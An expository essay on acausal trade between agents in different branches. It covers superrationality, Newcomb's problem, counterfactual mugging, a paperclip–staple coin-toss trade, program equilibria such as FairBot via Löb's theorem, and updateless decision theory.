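# Acausal trade between agents in different branches: when it is consistent to commit to it and to keep it

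## What acausal trade between branches is

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents that cannot affect or signal to each other. Each gives something up to do what the other wants, because it has reason to think the other does the same. One agent may know enough about the other to predict its actions, or the two may reason so similarly that whatever one decides, the other probably decides too. Acausal trade is a young and contested topic in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose when they are uncertain what will result from their choices. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, describes this kind of cooperation as speculative.

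In ordinary trade, a buyer who takes the goods without paying loses her good name, the seller refuses to deal with her again, and a court may make her pay. Acausal trade has none of these deterrents. *Acausal trade* (Fox, 2012), an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, says that the agents need not even be certain that the other exists. The only safeguard is that an agent's partner can predict a plan to cheat as easily as a plan to cooperate, so an agent that intends to back out at the last moment should expect its partner to have allowed for that.

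The agents may be in different branches, where a branch is one way things can turn out, such as a coin landing heads. Before a coin toss, two agents can both welcome a deal under which whoever wins helps the other. Once the coin lands, the winner learns that it has to help, and that the help it hoped to receive would come only in the branch where it lost. The problem is whether the winner should still help.

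### From superrationality to trade

The idea grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), two cooperators get $3 each and two defectors get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who both reason this way get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

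Hofstadter thought this analysis missed that if reasoning alone settles the question, everyone who reasons well will reach the same answer. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 likewise both get 39 without communicating. Good reasoners will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and they all do better if they all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason like this and count on one another to do so. He also tried the game on twenty friends, each playing a single round against the other nineteen. Universal cooperation would have paid each of them $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which gave each defector $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, so superrationality failed to predict what clever people do. The experiment does not refute it as an argument about ideal reasoners who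 know that the others are ideal too.

Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma comes closer to trade between branches. Twenty leading rational thinkers each receive a letter offering a billion dollars to anyone who replies, provided that exactly one of them does. They are not allowed to find out who the others are, and the winner cannot share the money. Nobody wins if all twenty reason alike and reply, or if none of them replies. His solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only on one particular number. This gives each player a little under a 2 percent chance of winning, rather than no chance.

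But a player whose roll comes up bad wins nothing by holding back, so she may as well send in her name. Hofstadter answers that someone who would do this never decided to abide by the die, whatever she told herself. For people who doubt their own willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result. His answer explains what counts as a decision, but it doesn't give the player with the bad roll a reason to hold back. In this game, though, she gains nothing by cheating if the others reason as she does, because everyone with a bad roll then sends in a name and nobody gets the billion.

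Reliance on other people's reasoning is also fragile, as Hofstadter saw when the mathematician Bob Wolf described another case to him. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes is certain to get $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain and Wolf would push. A slight suspicion that one of the twenty might waver gives everyone a reason to waver. Because everyone can see this, the suspicion grows until pushing looks like the only sensible course. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

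Leslie (1991) extends the argument to places that no signal can reach. He supposes that his exact double lives in another half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too, and a second bird dies. Leslie says that he "quasi-causes" the second death. This is not true causation, but in his view it is just as good for getting things done. He finds hints of the idea in a 1979 paper by David Lewis, which argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's Problem, and he complains that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points.

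Gary Drescher explained the connection in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. His book *Good and Real* (2006) also treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as arguably a case of Newcomb's Problem. In Newcomb's Problem, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Drescher would take the opaque box alone. He argues that a choice should depend on what would be the case if one acted in a given way, which can include things the act neither causes nor changes. On this view, the agent has a choice about the million even though the contents of the box are already fixed.

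Drescher then makes both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the larger box only for someone who would still leave the thousand behind after seeing the million. Drescher would leave it, though he concedes that this is shockingly counterintuitive. This problem is a close precursor of the one about branches, because the agent gives something up for the sake of an outcome it can already see is settled.

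Drescher's most useful step for explaining cooperation is to drop the assumption that the person I help must be the one who helps me. My decision whether to help one person may mirror a third person's decision whether to help me, even if they never learn what I did. Drescher acknowledges that the argument assumes everyone involved is perfectly rational and knows that the others are. He also says that he knows of no satisfactory treatment of what happens when they are only roughly rational, and that he has no finished theory of the "would be if" relation on which the whole argument depends.

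Trade proper begins when the players want different things, unlike in all these cases, where they are alike and want the same sort of thing. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extended superrationality to agents with other values who live elsewhere in a very large universe. He argued that taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account. According to Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, pursuing one goal in one place may bring diminishing returns, and agents may also care about what happens elsewhere, so everyone can benefit if everyone pursues a mixture of everyone's goals. Nobody can enforce this, so the agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma with a great many players. Treutlein reserves the term "acausal trade" for agents that reach agreement by simulating each other, and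 calls cooperation that rests on correlation alone "evidential cooperation". The wider use of "acausal trade" covers both.

### Real, merely possible and impossible branches

A branch may be real. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, when a device responds to a quantum event with two possible outcomes, both outcomes exist, each with its own copy of the observer. An agent that gives something up in such a branch may therefore be taking part in an exchange that an agent in the other branch actually completes.

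A branch may be merely possible. If there is only one world and the coin landed heads, the tails branch had a chance of occurring but does not exist, so there is no counterpart in it to receive anything the agent gives up after heads.

A branch may also be impossible. Suppose the deal depends on whether some distant digit of pi is odd or even, and neither agent has computed it. Both can reasonably assign a probability of one half to either outcome. But if the digit is odd, it could not have been even, so the branch in which it is even was never possible.

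People who accept a deal in one of the three cases are often reluctant to accept it in another, even when the arithmetic is the same in all three. Their answer about a coin toss also depends on how they think the toss works, because a quantum toss belongs with the real branches on the many-worlds view but not on a one-world view.

### The coin trade

A paperclip maximizer, a stock example in this literature, is an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. A staple maximizer cares only about how many staples exist. A fair coin decides which of them controls the universe. If it lands heads, the paperclip maximizer controls a universe that can hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If it lands tails, the staple maximizer controls one that can hold 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips. Each agent can reliably predict what the other would do with control. Under the proposed deal, whichever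 agent wins hands the universe over to the other.

The example adapts a problem from Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which uses the parity of the millionth digit of pi instead of the coin. These are the results as the paperclip maximizer values them, and the staple maximizer's are symmetric.

| Paperclip maximizer, if it wins | Staple maximizer, if it wins | Paperclips after heads | Paperclips after tails | Expected paperclips before the toss |
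|---|---|---|---|---|
| hands over | hands over | 0 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 |
| keeps | keeps | 10^10 | 0 | 5 × 10^9 |
| keeps | hands over | 10^10 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9 |
| hands over | keeps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the coin toss, the swap gives each agent a half chance of 10^20 of its own good instead of a half chance of 10^10, which is ten billion times better in expectation. If the coin lands heads, the paperclip maximizer gets 10^10 paperclips by backing out and none by keeping the deal, and the staple maximizer controls nothing it could offer in exchange. The Platonia player with a bad roll, by contrast, has nothing to gain by backing out.

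A commenter on Wei Dai's problem suggested counting four agents instead of two, a winner and a loser in each branch, which makes the structure easier to see. The winner after heads gives to the loser after heads, hoping that the winner after tails will give to the loser after tails. No agent that gives receives anything in the same branch, which is an extreme case of Drescher's point about helpers and helped. The same commenter noticed that the deal is already a Prisoner's Dilemma before the toss. Each agent does best if the other hands over and it does not, though this adds only 5 × 10^9 to an expected 5 × 10^19. The commenter was also bothered, reasonably, that learning the result seems to make things worse whatever the result is. If knowledge of the toss undoes the deal, the winner can expect 10^10 of its own good and the loser none, whereas each could expect 5 × 10^19 before learning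 the result.

### The terms of the dispute

An agent judges the swap *ex ante* if it does so before learning which branch it is in, and *ex post* if it does so afterward. The swap is excellent ex ante but a complete loss ex post, at least for a winner that counts only what happens in its own branch. A *policy* is a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does for each thing it might observe, such as "if I win, I hand over" or "if I win, I keep". An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best according to its starting beliefs and follows it whatever it later learns. An *updateful* agent chooses each act using its updated beliefs.

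Two older rules evaluate acts. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. In Newcomb's Problem, that means taking both boxes, since nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque one. Under *evidential decision theory*, she should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. That means taking only the opaque box, because doing so is excellent evidence that it contains a million dollars.

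In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable, roughly, if an agent who was sure of following it could rationally settle on it in advance. A plan is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what it requires at each choice point. Schwarz finds that, contrary to what one would expect, an attractive form of causal decision theory makes a plan choosable but not implementable in a variant of Newcomb's Problem. The swap looks choosable in his sense, at least if the other side can be relied on, and the dispute is over whether it is implementable.

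One way to avoid the difficulty is *precommitment*, which means taking a step now that fixes what one will do later. An agent might sign an enforceable contract, rewrite its own program, or press Hofstadter's button. But as another comment under Wei Dai's problem points out, the agent has to do this before it learns the facts, and has to foresee every situation that the commitment should cover.

A way of deciding is *reflectively consistent* if an agent using it would not, on reflection, choose to replace it with another. A participant in the same discussion turned this into a test, which also applies to the coin. Before the toss, an agent that would keep the universe once it knew it had won is offered the chance to become one that would hand the universe over. If the staple maximizer will match whichever kind of agent it turns out to be, the agent accepts, because it gets a half chance of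 10^20 paperclips instead of a half chance of 10^10. Its way of deciding therefore leads it to choose a different one. One can read this as proof that the original way of deciding is defective, or as a reminder that commitments are useful, which is no reason to change the way of deciding.

### Committing, keeping, and deals never made

Based on the arithmetic, an agent should commit to the coin trade before the toss if its commitment secures the other's. If the two can meet and sign a binding agreement, the trade is an ordinary contract, like two farmers insuring each other against hail, and there is little to object to. If they cannot meet, each again faces the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, and whether to commit depends on whether prediction or correlation can secure the other's commitment without a signed agreement.

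An agent has to decide whether to keep a commitment only if it can still back out. If a machine will transfer control regardless of what the agent now wants, the agent has nothing left to decide. But if the agent only promised or resolved to transfer control, it must decide, after the coin lands heads, whether having done so gives it a reason to give up 10^10 paperclips.

Another question is whether an agent should honour a deal that it would have made but never did. In Wei Dai's version, the paperclip maximizer wakes up already in control, having promised nothing. The staple maximizer argues that the paperclip maximizer should hand over control anyway, because it would have wanted to commit to the swap if someone had asked while it was still ignorant. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor asks for $100 after tails, and would have paid $10,000 after heads only to someone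 who pays after tails. There too, the agent first hears of the arrangement when it is asked to pay. Someone who thinks that promises bind can still say that she owes nothing in either case, because she made no promise.

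## How agents that cannot interact can each gain by serving the other's aims

Both agents can expect to gain so much from the coin trade because the winner always gets a universe better suited to the other agent's goal than to its own. If the winner's universe could instead hold 10^20 of its own good and only 10^10 of the other's, trading would leave each agent with a half chance of 10^10 of its own good instead of a half chance of 10^20. If it could hold 10^20 of either, the trade would change nothing in expectation, since each agent would have a half chance of 10^20 of its own good with or without it. Two agents with different goals can therefore gain from a deal between branches only if one can give up something and lose less than the other gains.

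### Where the gains come from

In a toy case with the same structure, one agent values time above everything and another values space. Either may find itself in a world with plenty of one and little of the other. If the time agent lands in a roomy world that won't last long, it can do little for itself there but a great deal for the space agent. Neither knows beforehand which kind of world it will get, so both can expect more of what they value if each agrees to use for the other whatever it can't use well for itself. The mismatch between what an agent values and what it can efficiently make can be much milder than in the coin trade. If each agent is only half as efficient at making its own good as at making the other's, swapping still doubles what each can expect.

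Both agents can also gain when they are equally good at making either thing, as long as each cares less about an extra unit the more it already has. Treutlein's account of cooperation in large worlds includes such diminishing returns. Suppose the winner of a coin toss controls 100 units of resources, and each agent values n units spent on its goal at the square root of n. If the winner keeps everything, each agent has a half chance of a value of 10, which is 5 in expectation. If the winner always spends half on the loser's goal, each agent gets about 7.07 however the coin lands. Even a small gift raises both agents' expected value, because the winner's hundredth unit is worth about 0.05 to the winner and 1 to a loser who has nothing. The two maximizers in the coin trade can't gain in this way because they value the last paperclip or staple as much as the first, so their gains come entirely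 from the mismatch.

Insurance uses the same arithmetic. Suppose two farmers have one field each, and hail will destroy exactly one field and leave the other to yield 100 sacks of grain. A farmer who values grain as the agents above value resources prefers a certain 50 sacks to an even chance of 100 or none. Economists call this preference risk aversion, and in the standard theory it is the same thing as the declining value of additional units. The benefit of sharing risk therefore comes from diminishing returns. Economists have used risk sharing to study what happens to a deal once the parties learn the outcome.

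### Why the deal has to come before the news

The farmers have to agree before the hail falls. Afterward one of them has 100 sacks and the other has nothing to offer her, so unless she has already signed an agreement, she has no selfish reason to share. Learning which of them has the grain is enough to end the chance to trade, even though their tastes and the total amount of grain are the same as before.

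In the model in Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), people trade claims to corn that pay out only in a particular state of the world. If someone announces the true state before the market opens, claims on any other state become worthless. Anyone who held mostly those claims is poorer, and it is too late to insure. Risk-averse people would therefore pay a knowledgeable outsider not to tell them the true state until they had traded. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although Jacques Drèze had identified the possibility earlier.

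The news does this damage only if it prevents trades that people would otherwise have made. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone starts with the same holdings, beliefs and tastes, so nobody trades, and a public announcement doesn't change expected utility. He also finds no reason to avoid the news once people have traded to the positions they want. News can also help people decide what to produce and how to prepare. *The Two Faces of Information* models both the benefit and the harm, and finds conditions under which free, accurate public information is socially undesirable. Hirshleifer extends his analysis to facts that stay hidden until someone works them out. One of his examples is the millionth digit of pi, and Wei Dai's version of the coin trade depends on whether that digit is odd or even.

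In Hirshleifer's model the news comes all at once, while in Yıldız's *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (2002) it arrives gradually. Two risk-averse agents each own an asset that will pay a dividend on a fixed date, and they bargain over how to share the risk while public signals come in. Neither is impatient, and any division that is feasible at the start stays feasible to the end. But as they learn more, some contracts become unacceptable to one or the other. By the payment date, any contract would only transfer wealth from one agent to the other, so the loser would refuse it. Yıldız proves that agreeing immediately is always an equilibrium if the agents can write a rich enough set of contracts, they make their offers one at a time, and each offer expires at once.

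The last of these provisos matters a lot. Suppose one farmer offers to pool the grain, and the other may wait for the hail before she answers. She will accept if she has lost her crop and decline if she hasn't. The first farmer then gets 50 sacks or none, whereas without the offer he would have got 100 or none. Yıldız shows that in this case the first agent offers no trade at all. An agent in the coin trade is in the same position if its partner will look at the coin before deciding whether to go through with the swap.

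The farmers can solve this with a contract and a court. Agents in different branches need something else to link what each one does to what the other does.

### How strong the connection has to be

The paperclip maximizer is a giver if it would hand over the universe after heads, and a keeper if it would not. Let q be the probability that the staple maximizer hands over the universe after tails given that the paperclip maximizer is a giver, and let r be the same probability given that the paperclip maximizer is a keeper.

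A giver gets no paperclips after heads, and after tails it gets 10^20 with probability q. It therefore expects ½ × q × 10^20. A keeper gets 10^10 after heads, and after tails it gets 10^20 with probability r, so it expects ½ × 10^10 + ½ × r × 10^20. The halves cancel, and giving is the better policy when

(q − r) × 10^20 > 10^10.

The difference between q and r therefore has to be more than one in ten billion.

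A high q alone is not a reason to give. If the staple maximizer gives unconditionally, q and r are both 1, and an agent that keeps expects slightly more than one that gives. There is also no reason to give to a partner that always keeps.

The required difference is tiny only because the payoffs are so unequal. If the winner's universe could hold 10 of its own good or 20 of the other's, (q − r) × 20 would have to exceed 10, so q would have to exceed r by more than one half. The results for several kinds of partner are below. A predicting partner gives if it expects the other to be a giver and keeps otherwise.

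| Partner | q | r | A giver expects | A keeper expects | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always gives | 1 | 1 | 10 | 15 | keep |
| always keeps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | keep |
| predicts perfectly | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | give |
| predicts correctly 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 7 | give |
| predicts correctly 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 8 | keep |

In general, with a fair coin, giving is the better policy only if q − r exceeds the cost of giving divided by the benefit of receiving. If the cost equals the benefit, giving is not the better policy even with a perfect predictor. For a partner whose predictions are correct with probability a, q − r is 2a − 1, so with the modest payoffs its accuracy has to exceed 75 percent. In counterfactual mugging, where the agent risks $100 for a chance at $10,000, accuracy above 50.5 percent is enough. The coin trade requires accuracy barely above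 chance.

This is only slightly reassuring. If a difference of one in ten billion is enough to favour giving, an equally small difference in the other direction favours keeping, so an agent would have to know which direction the difference goes.

The inequality also doesn't explain why q should differ from r. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether a bare correlation between two agents' choices is enough. Prediction is a more definite mechanism, and computer scientists have worked out several versions of it in detail.

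### Programs that read each other

In the clearest case, each player in a game submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates it with IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two IsMeBots cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but if one player substitutes a program that defects, the other player's IsMeBot defects too. In the terms used above, q is 1 and r is 0.

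According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can achieve any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. But the programs behind the theorem are brittle. If someone adds a comment to one copy of IsMeBot, or rewrites it in another programming language, the two versions defect against each other. This is especially a problem for the coin trade, because one program pursues paperclips and the other pursues staples, so their code will never match unless the designers keep the goals out of the part that the programs compare.

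A more natural method is to run the other program and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. Cooper and colleagues describe Oesterheld's 2019 solution, a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without starting another simulation. Each run above it then copies the one below, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average.

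This method loses very little reliability. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only in the 5 percent of cases where it doesn't check the other program. In the coin trade, this makes q equal to 1 and r equal to 0.05, a large enough difference even for the modest payoffs.

Simulation works less well with more than two players. Unless ε is large, a program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two others, starts more simulations than it finishes and may never stop. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which sets how deep they all simulate, and recover almost all of Tennenholtz's result. They also prove that programs relying on simulation can't achieve all of that result without shared randomness, and it isn't obvious where agents in different branches would get a shared random sequence.

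### Cooperation by proof

Programs can also reason about each other without running each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as its system of arithmetic proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

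Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and that every one of them either got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. By this theorem, a system like ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" only for those X that it can prove anyway.

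The argument carries over to the coin trade. Suppose each agent leaves its decision to a program. If its agent wins, the program searches for a proof that the other program would hand over if the other agent won. It hands over if the search succeeds and keeps if the search fails. Let A be the statement that the paperclip program hands over after heads, and let B be the statement that the staple program hands over after tails. The proof below follows the one in Barasz and colleagues, who credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev.

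1. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that if B has a proof, then A is true, because the paperclip program hands over when it finds a proof of B. In the same way, if A has a proof, then B is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. A proof of the combined statement "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly the kind of statement that Löb's theorem is about, and the system has just proved it. By the theorem, the system can also prove "A and B".
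5. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and each hands over the universe if its agent wins.

The argument works even though only one of the agents ever wins. A program's code determines what it would do if given the input that its agent had won, so this can be proved whether or not the coin ever lands that way. After heads, the paperclip program hands over what the trade requires because it has proved what the staple program would do after tails, even though the staple program never gets control.

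Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent when two FairBots meet. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs cooperate because FairBot looks for a reason to cooperate. If each program instead cooperated by default and defected only on finding a proof that its opponent would defect, the same five steps would lead both to defect. An agent that wants to trade in this way therefore needs a partner that reasons well and looks for reasons to cooperate rather than reasons to defect.

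These programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do, so Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs up to a certain length. Two such FairBots defect if the limit is too low for them to find a proof, and cooperate once it is high enough. The programs needn't be copies of each other, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within a high enough limit, that the other does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the argument for programs with no limit as a case of program equilibrium. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

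FairBot forgoes a gain by cooperating with programs that would cooperate whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by adding a condition. PrudentBot must also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator. In the coin trade, it would keep the universe if its partner always gave. Someone who hands over the universe unconditionally therefore gives a selfish partner no reason to reciprocate.

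This shows that two selfish agents can coherently make their conduct depend on each other's without either acting on the other during the game, but not that agents in different branches are in a position to do so. The programs start with each other's source code, which somebody has to supply. Cooper and colleagues add that if a program is hard to interpret, as a large neural network is, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Simulation works better with opaque programs, but it still requires having the program.

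### Arguments and contracts instead of simulations

Two civilizations can reach an acausal agreement by reasoning about each other, though stories about acausal trade often have them simulate each other in full. Full simulation takes far more computation, because every layer of the nested simulation has to contain another whole civilization. In an argument, each civilization can refer to the other's reasoning in a single line.

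Payor's Lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, gives a short version of the argument, which takes six lines when written formally. Let X be the statement that everyone in some group cooperates, and suppose the members all cooperate if they can prove "if X has a proof, then X". A proof of X would immediately give a proof of that conditional, because whatever is true is also true on any condition. The members would then cooperate, making X true. This establishes that if X has a proof, then X. The members can prove this by the same reasoning, so they cooperate.

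An agent could also consider many partners at once, by asking what a broad population of agents would agree on and doing that, instead of working out what one distant agent would like. Some advocates of this approach expect the results to resemble ordinary norms, such as not entering someone's territory without consent, more than bargains. They may be right, but the coin trade is somewhat different because it is a deal with one particular agent about one particular universe, and a general norm of respecting boundaries doesn't require the winner to give that universe away.

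Agents can also avoid full simulations by sharing a contract, which here means a small computation that each agent lets decide some narrow part of what it does. The contract gives the same answers wherever an agent consults it, just as 23 plus 17 is 40 whoever adds them. It can therefore weigh all the branches together and choose what its followers should do in each. In the coin trade, it might require the winner to make the transfer if the loser also follows the contract. The two maximizers could then coordinate on this one point even if they were too large and complicated to predict in general.

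One objection is that no one can know whether a huge, messy agent will actually follow the contract rather than ignore it while others comply. One answer is to build an estimate of compliance into the contract, so that its instructions depend on how many of the agents that might consult it are likely to comply, much as some fundraising pledges bind only if enough people sign. I think this is only a partial answer. The contract makes prediction easier, because each agent only has to predict whether the other follows it. But if the paperclip maximizer has no idea whether the staple maximizer's compliance depends on its own, it can't tell whether q exceeds r.

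### Backing out at the last moment

One objection is that an agent could go along with the trade and then keep the universe for itself at the last moment. Critch considers the strongest form of this objection. Two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers simultaneously. By the time one is ready to print, the other has already found its proof and made its decision. Nothing the first prints can change the other's answer, so it seems that the first should print "defect" and collect the higher payoff.

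Critch replies that no program can get FairBot to cooperate while defecting itself. A last-minute switch to "defect" would have to be in the program's code from the start, where FairBot can read it. FairBot would then find no proof that the program cooperates, and would defect too.

For readable programs, this seems to me to fully answer the objection that the arrangement invites cheating. Other agents will sometimes cheat successfully, but the inequality already accounts for that. If a partner recognizes nine givers in ten but mistakes one keeper in ten for a giver, q is 0.9 and r is 0.1. Then q − r is 0.8, so giving is still the better policy even with the modest payoffs.

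But the coin trade differs from the game in Critch's example in where the loss from defecting falls. With his payoffs, a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 when it could have had 2, so it is worse off in the world it is actually in. A paperclip maximizer that keeps the universe after heads has 10^10 paperclips when it could have had none. Being disposed to do this greatly reduces the number of paperclips it can expect, but after heads all of that loss is in the branch where the coin landed tails. Critch's reply shows that the other side can allow for a defection, but leaves open whether an agent that knows the coin landed heads has any reason not to defect.

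### Finding a partner

The other objection is that an agent cannot know who its partners are. There are far more possible agents than any mind could examine one by one, and for every agent that would reward an act there may be another that would punish it. A standard objection to Pascal's wager is similar: many possible gods make conflicting demands.

Suppose that some fraction of the agents that might win after tails reward givers, a smaller fraction reward keepers, and the rest ignore the choice. Then q − r in the inequality is the first fraction minus the second. If 3 percent reward givers and 2 percent reward keepers, q − r is 0.01, which is easily enough to justify giving in the coin trade but far too small with the modest payoffs. An agent that couldn't tell which fraction was larger would have no reason to give, whatever the stakes.

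However, some branches are much easier to think about than others. An agent that knows about a particular coin toss can easily picture the branch where the coin landed the other way, and vice versa. Each agent knows roughly what situation the other is in, and knows that the other can work out the same about it. They don't need to estimate how common various kinds of mind are across a large universe. The difficulty of finding partners is therefore a strong objection to trading with unknown agents in remote places, but a much weaker one to trading across a coin toss that both sides know about.

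In the coin trade the position is better still, because the loser exists too. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, the staple maximizer asks the paperclip maximizer in person for the universe. Its claim that it would have handed over the universe if it had won is weak evidence, since it has every reason to say so. But if the paperclip maximizer can read its code, it can find out what the staple maximizer would have done. The agents might also have studied each other before the toss, in their shared past. Counterfactual mugging simply stipulates a partner that predicts reliably. If a story includes neither a predictor nor readable code, the agent has to estimate q and r from general considerations, and I see no reason to expect those estimates to be accurate to one part in ten billion.

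### What the partner has to predict

Whatever mechanism connects the two agents must track what each does after learning that it has won. In the program example, the staple program tries to prove that the paperclip program hands over *after heads*. A proof that the paperclip maximizer approved of the swap before the toss, or sincerely intended to go through with it, would not help.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer sincerely resolves beforehand to hand over the universe if the coin lands heads, but would reconsider on seeing heads and keep it. In the inequality, it counts as an agent that keeps the universe. A partner that predicts well will foresee this and keep the universe after tails. To gain from the trade, the paperclip maximizer must be an agent that would hand over the universe even when it knows that the coin has landed heads and that it will get no paperclips in return.

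## The view that the deal should be kept after the facts are known

On the updateless view, it is rational for the winner to hand over the universe even after the coin has landed. This doesn't follow even if an agent benefits from being the kind that would hand it over, because irrationality can be beneficial too. For example, people may not dare to cheat a man known for reckless rages. Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein have argued for versions of the updateless view, often using a problem with one agent instead of two.

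### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest predictor called Omega asks the agent for $100 after a coin lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't earn a reputation. It first hears of the arrangement after the toss, too late to sign a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. It can't pay for the sake of a copy in another quantum branch either, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches. Only the agent's way of thinking, which he calls its "ritual of cognition", could lead it to pay.

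With a perfect predictor, a policy of refusing is worth nothing, and a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, paying is the better policy when (2a − 1) × 10,000 > 100, which gives the 50.5 percent threshold mentioned earlier. At 90 percent accuracy, the expected value of paying is $4,450. The expected value of refusing is $500, because Omega sometimes mistakes an agent that refuses for one that pays.

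These figures all use the odds from before the toss. After tails, an agent that pays is $100 poorer. A commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin landed heads and Omega apologised for not handing over $10,000, because it had foreseen a refusal. Anyone who heard this would wish they had been the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person requires paying when asked. Another commenter replies that the coin has already landed tails, so the two outcomes are no longer equally likely. Both are right about the odds they use, but they disagree about which odds should guide the choice.

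Another comment gives a more everyday version of counterfactual mugging. A company is selling the last two of a hundred $100 tickets, and one of the two must win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Several people in the discussion would pay Bob back even though the ticket is now worthless. But Bob spent money on your behalf, you will see him again, and he might have given you a winning ticket even if you wouldn't have paid him for a losing one. Counterfactual mugging has none of these features, so a person can repay Bob and refuse Omega without contradiction.

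### The updateless rule

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) starts from an algorithm that has access to its own source code and to everything it remembers and perceives, and asks what the algorithm should output. His answer became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact statement of a later version. Before considering any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every function f that assigns an output to each possible input:

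EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The sum is over every possible course of events E. M(f, E) is the probability of E under the agent's starting beliefs if it implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total, and when it receives an input X, it does whatever f* assigns to X. The input determines which part of the policy applies but doesn't change the probabilities used to choose the policy.

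Acting on the best overall policy usually leads to the same choices as ordinary updating. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella does best with the policy "take it if it's cloudy, leave it if it's clear", and someone who sees clouds and updates will also take it. What she does under a cloudy sky has no effect on how wet she gets under a clear one, so the value of the policy is a sum with a separate term for each observation, and she can maximize each term on its own. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent receives after heads depends on what it would do after tails, so it can't maximize the terms separately.

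MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the difference using diagrams of causes and effects. Alongside each ordinary variable, such as the agent's act, they add another that fixes how the ordinary variable responds to its circumstances. For an act, this added variable is the agent's policy. An accurate prediction depends on the policy, so Omega can predict what the agent would do after tails even when the coin lands heads. In their scheme, an evidential agent that is updateful chooses the act d with the highest value of

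E[U | act = d, observation = o],

while an updateless one chooses the policy π with the highest value of

E[U | policy = π].

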